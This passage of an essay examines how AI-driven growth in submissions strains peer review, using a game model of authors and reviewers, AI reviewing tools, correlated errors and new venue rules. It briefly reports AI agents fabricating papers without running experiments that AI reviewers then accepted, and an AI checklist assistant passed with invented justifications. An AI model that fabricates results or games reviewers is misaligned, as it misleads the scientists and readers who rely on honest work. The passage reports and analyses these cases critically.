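In this model, capacity fixes the share of papers that reviewers check. In practice, reviewers also decide how carefully to work. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* models the decisions of authors and reviewers as a game. Authors choose between research aimed at acceptance and exploratory research, which may contribute more but is less certain to be recognised. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on quick signs of quality. Over time, each group shifts towards whichever practice brings it greater rewards.

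In the paper's illustrative example, an author gains 1 from an acceptance and loses 0.1 by producing a paper aimed at acceptance, or 0.2 by producing an exploratory one. Careful reviewers accept 45% of papers aimed at acceptance and 65% of exploratory papers, while proxy reviewers accept 65% and 45%. The author's payoff is the chance of acceptance minus the loss from producing the paper.

| Author's strategy | Payoff if all review is careful | Payoff if all review is by proxy |
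|---|---|---|
| Aim at acceptance | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Explore | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Authors gain more from exploring than from writing for acceptance as long as fewer than a quarter of reviews are by proxy. The threshold is that low because papers written for acceptance take less effort to produce, so authors begin switching to them while most review is still careful.

Reviewers have a threshold too. Papers aimed at acceptance add to their workload, and the heavier the workload, the more time they save by skimming. In the example, careful review is worth 0.2 more to a reviewer than proxy review if every author explores, and 0.2 less if every author aims at acceptance. The two kinds of review are worth the same when half of the authors explore and half aim at acceptance.

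The game therefore has two stable outcomes. If fewer than a quarter of reviews are proxy reviews and fewer than half of authors are acceptance-oriented, careful review rewards exploration and exploration keeps the workload manageable, so both spread until all reviewers review carefully and all authors explore. If both shares are above these thresholds, they grow until all reviews are proxy reviews and all authors are acceptance-oriented. If only one share is above its threshold, the outcome depends on whether reviewers or authors adapt faster.

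The bad outcome can last even if nobody wants it, because neither authors nor reviewers benefit from changing unless the other side changes first. An author who explores when all reviewers skim earns 0.25 instead of 0.55, and a reviewer who reads carefully when all authors aim at acceptance loses 0.2.

This is why temporary support can have lasting effects. Suppose that 80% of authors aim at acceptance, 80% of reviews are by proxy, and a conference starts giving reviewers an extra reward of 0.3 for careful work. Careful review then becomes more rewarding than proxy review, even with a heavy workload, so it spreads. Once proxy reviews fall below a quarter of the total, exploring becomes more rewarding than aiming at acceptance, and authors begin to switch. Their switch lightens the workload, and eventually reviewers prefer careful work even without the bonus. In the simulation, the conference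 recovered when the bonus lasted 43 units of time but slid back when it was shorter. These units do not correspond to months or years, so a conference could not rely on a fixed date for ending the support and would have to watch how authors and reviewers behave.

Faster paper production can also eliminate the outcome in which authors explore and reviewers are careful. If acceptance-oriented authors submit two papers in the time an explorer takes to submit one, their payoff under careful review doubles to 0.70, exceeding the 0.45 for exploring. Better reviewing alone therefore cannot restore exploration.

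### What the models leave out

Neither model uses measurements from a real venue. Nobody has estimated the pressure on ICLR in this way or worked out its thresholds, and *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* presents its game as a warning about a mechanism, not a forecast for any conference. The game also assumes the harm, by giving each accepted exploratory paper a scientific value of 1 and each acceptance-oriented one 0.6. The conference accepts the same number of papers in the bad outcome, but their total value falls by 40%. If acceptance-oriented papers were worth 1.2 instead, the "bad" outcome would be better for science.

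Several simplifications could matter in practice. The first model selects papers for checking at random, whereas reviewers can focus on surprising or important claims. If they do this well, checking half the claims may prevent much more than half the harm to readers. But people who have time to check may not do so, and checks can fail. Many authors also care about being right for its own sake.

Reviewing capacity can also grow with submissions. Conferences commonly ask authors to review, so a new research group adds reviewers as well as papers and may leave the load on each reviewer unchanged. One person who submits four more papers with AI's help increases that load. Submission counts do not show how much of the growth comes from new researchers and how much from existing ones submitting more.

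A conference could test the pressure model by rerunning the code behind a sample of papers, recording how long this takes and how often it changes a decision, and comparing the original scores with the results. If the scores closely matched the results at a conference with little time to check and a lot of noise, the model would be wrong or missing something important.

### What AI reviewers can do

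By the formula, pressure falls when there are fewer claims, when each check takes less time, or when there is more capacity for checking. AI reviewers seem to help with the last two, since they read quickly and conferences can run many at once.

AI tools that check papers are least controversial when used before submission. In *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) describe a tool based on Google's Gemini models that looks for technical errors, weak experiments and unclear writing. Only a paper's authors see its comments, and ICLR does not use them in its decisions. In a pilot at STOC, 94% of participants found the feedback helpful and 85% said it made their paper clearer. At ICML, another leading machine learning conference, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant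 gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Among respondents with experimental results, 31% ran new experiments because of the feedback.

These are authors' own reports, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to respond. But the benefit could be large, because reviewers spend no time on gaps that authors fix before submission. The tool also identifies problems that human reviewers might raise, so an author with a false finding can use it to make the paper harder to fault while the finding remains false.

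AI also writes reviews. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. Ma is doubtful about relying on such reviews because, in tests of automatic error detection, current systems missed far too many significant errors to act as a filter. In adversarial tests that *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites, AI reviewers also accepted many papers that AI agents had fabricated without running any experiments.

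AI reviewers may also overlook originality. The same paper reports that language models focus more on technical validity and less on novelty than human experts do. In a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, human evaluators were more likely to choose proposals that people had rated as novel, but GPT-4o was not. The study was small and tested only one older model. If the pattern holds more widely, AI review would add to the narrowing of topics that researchers have already observed among scientists who use AI.

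*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review* argues that AI should check claims rather than score papers. If a study reported a 0.5-point improvement in image recognition, an AI reviewer that imitates people might praise its novelty and ask for two more citations. An AI auditor would instead run the code with many random seeds and several settings, then report how often the improvement appears. People could inspect the results and reuse the test on the next study. The paper also suggests that authors name one main claim and say how to test it, since nobody can properly check ten loosely connected claims.

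Even an automatic check can become a formality if it accepts written claims as evidence. At NeurIPS in 2024, an AI assistant helped authors complete a checklist about good research practice, but they could pass its check with invented justifications. A log from running a program is much harder to fake convincingly, and someone else can examine it.

Ma wants authors to make checking easier by submitting a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram of the argument that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions. It is modelled on the plans that mathematicians use to divide up a long Lean proof. The author prepares it once, so reviewers and readers don't each have to reconstruct the argument from the text. If a blueprint took the author ten hours and saved four reviewers two hours each, the time saved would equal the time spent once one serious reader also saved two hours. Ma has built only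 a prototype, and a language model could presumably produce a tidy blueprint for a bad argument, but reviewers would at least know which piece of evidence to examine.

### Errors that the author and the reviewer share

An AI reviewer that uses the author's language model tends to miss the same errors, so it adds less checking capacity than it seems to. Suppose the author's model has corrected 80 of the 100 errors in its draft. A reviewer that normally finds 80% of errors would catch 16 of the remaining 20 if its misses were unrelated to the author's, but only 8 if the correlation between their misses were 0.5.

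A conference could easily overestimate such a reviewer. In a test on papers by people, the reviewer might catch 80% of the errors, but then catch only 40% in papers that the same model had written and corrected. The correlation of 0.5 is invented, and we lack measurements for scientific papers. But the direction of the effect is clear enough to justify testing AI reviewers on errors that survived an AI author's own checks.

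Using several AI reviewers does not solve the problem if they are all alike. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* says that agreement among agents that share a model or training data should not count as independent confirmation. It proposes a committee of AI agents with different tasks and a human jury for serious disputes.

### Integrity checks and judgements of quality

A venue also has to decide how to use the results of automatic checks. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, distinguishes two uses. Integrity filtering tests whether a paper is what it claims to be, which means that its citations exist, its text is not plagiarised, and its code and data reproduce its numbers. A sound paper must normally pass these tests, but a worthless one can pass them too. Epistemic filtering uses signs such as preregistration, replicability or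 robustness to rank papers by scientific value or reject them.

Hullman thinks AI is well suited to integrity filtering, but that research on AI review moves too easily from there to epistemic filtering. Among 40 recent papers on AI and scientific evaluation, Hullman found 23 that linked research quality to signs a machine can detect. These papers often show only that AI can detect the sign, and assume that scientists have already established what it means.

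An editor could not tell from replication rates alone which tests were well designed. A false claim can replicate every time if each replication repeats the same mistake, such as training on the test questions or comparing a method with a badly tuned baseline. A method that works may also fail to replicate if the benchmark is too small to show the improvement.

The share of reasonable analyses that support a claim can expose selective reporting, but support from 80% of 1,000 analyses does not mean the claim has an 80% chance of being true. The analyses are not a random sample, since somebody chose which ones counted as reasonable, and some may answer slightly different questions.

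In an example based on psychology studies, Hullman calculates how much two signals, statistical significance and the result of an exact replication, would help someone make a decision. Both helped in judging how large an effect was compared with the noise. But a reviewer who wanted to know whether the original study had the direction of the effect right would gain nothing from either signal, however accurately AI detected it.

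Many developers reply that people will make the final decision and can ignore a misleading flag. Hullman answers that if the developers cannot say when a flag is informative, an average reviewer is unlikely to know. Reviewers who lack time tend to rely on whatever a system shows them, and authors will soon learn what it flags. If uneven results across tests count against a paper, for example, researchers may avoid new methods that work very well on some tasks and badly on others, as early language models did.

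A group led by Baumann has called for a moratorium on AI in review until tests show that AI reviewers resist gaming. Hullman does not want a ban and considers this standard unattainable, since authors have a reason to produce any sign that affects decisions. Hullman instead proposes that developers state what each sign is evidence of, which decision it should inform, when it misleads, and how authors may respond to it.

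A conference cannot give 60,000 papers equal attention, and reviewers who refuse to use automatic signs will fall back on their own, such as a famous name or a confident tone. A check is probably best used to settle the particular claim it tests. If an improvement disappears when an auditor changes the random seed, the authors have to withdraw or explain it. That result is much weaker evidence about whether the idea behind the method deserves a second paper.

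### The rules that venues have adopted

STOC's organisers worry about the volume and quality of submissions, and about talks by authors who cannot answer basic questions about their own papers. They describe their new rules as experiments. The *Call for Papers* limits each person to five submissions and requires all authors to be human. Submissions carry the authors' names, and every paper has to be public before the deadline. Making papers public should discourage people from submitting unfinished drafts, and it lets reviewers give a paper to a language model without breaking confidentiality.

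The submission limit addresses the part of the game in which faster production makes careful review ineffective. But an author who submits five papers still has a large advantage over an author who submits one, and the limit doesn't stop newcomers from submitting one AI-written paper each. STOC's submissions roughly doubled despite the limit, but this doesn't show that the limit failed, because they might have grown even more without it.

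The most unusual rule concerns understanding and requires a 20- to 30-minute video for each paper, in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides, but an author must give the talk and be visible in it. Only the committee and the reviewers can see the video. They do not have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

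A video is better evidence about the author than about the theorem. Someone who can explain where a proof is difficult has probably gone through it, which is the first check readers expect of an author. However, a person could rehearse a script written by AI, and a few live questions would be harder to prepare for. The rule can also exclude correct results. Alpöge would have struggled to explain the middle of the Riemann proof, so a reviewer could have rejected the most important theorem of the year. That risk may be acceptable for a conference that exists partly so that people can learn from each other's talks, but a journal whose only job was to record true theorems should not adopt the rule.

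Watching all 1,665 videos once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. Watching one for each of ICLR's 60,000 papers would take 25,000 hours, so larger conferences would have to limit videos to papers that had passed an earlier stage.

arXiv, the online repository where many scientists post papers before peer review, has acted against careless use of AI. In October 2025, as Ma recounts, its computer science section stopped accepting survey articles that had not already passed peer review, because AI had made them so easy to write. In May 2026, it announced a one-year ban for anyone who submits a paper with clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes. Maruccia reports in TechSpot that moderators must document the evidence, that authors can appeal, and that a banned author has to publish in a reputable peer-reviewed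 venue before returning. This rule will catch people who did not read their own paper. It will miss anyone who deletes the chatbot's remarks and leaves the false results.

### Do people obey the disclosure rules?

STOC lets authors use AI freely but requires them to disclose any substantive use, not counting corrections to grammar and wording. Reviewers may also use AI if the authors consent, but they must describe how they used it. Such rules are hard to enforce because a careful person can use AI without leaving a trace, and people who expect disclosure to count against them have a reason to stay silent. There is little evidence so far on how many authors comply.

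ICML 2026 tested different rules on the use of language models in reviewing. *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) reports that the rules changed average scores by only 0.002 points across 24,661 submissions. Reviewers may have ignored the rules, or they may have obeyed them and AI made little difference to their scores. The average could also hide changes that cancel out. If AI help had raised the scores of weak papers and lowered those of strong ones by the same amount, the average would have stayed the same while the reviews became less useful.

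Disclosure also achieves little if nobody reads what authors disclose. Hullman cites an analysis of 201 articles in PLOS journals whose authors had registered a plan in advance. Only 14% of the articles had a reviewer who mentioned looking at the plan. An AI tool could compare every paper with its plan. This would be a sensible use under Hullman's distinction, as long as departures from the plan led to questions for the authors and not to automatic rejection.

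### Hiring by a few papers

People submit so many papers because jobs and grants often depend on them, and conference rules do not change that incentive. In November 2026, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in "How Will We Judge?" about a proposal from a group of theory faculty. They want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

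Some hiring committees and funders in Europe already judge researchers by a few papers. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts describes committees that ask each applicant for three papers and a research statement, and use the full publication list only to check that the applicant has enough experience. The German and Dutch research funders also look at a small number of works, and the European Research Council allows up to ten. The practice is far from universal. Every committee Huiberts had served on used it, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did.

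A candidate who expects such a committee gains almost nothing from a fourth paper and so has less reason to submit one. This reduces the number of claims conferences have to check, without requiring them to adopt a new rule. But candidates still have an incentive to select their most impressive results. A candidate could produce 100 papers with AI and attach the three that look best, and a committee that only skimmed them would reward that selection.

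The test of understanding is meant to prevent this, and hiring committees can carry it out much more easily than conferences can. A committee with five finalists has 15 papers to examine. At ten hours each, that is 150 hours of work, or 25 hours for each of six members, and the committee can question the candidates in person. A candidate may still explain a false result clearly and knowledgeably, so some of those hours should go to rerunning the code or checking the proof.
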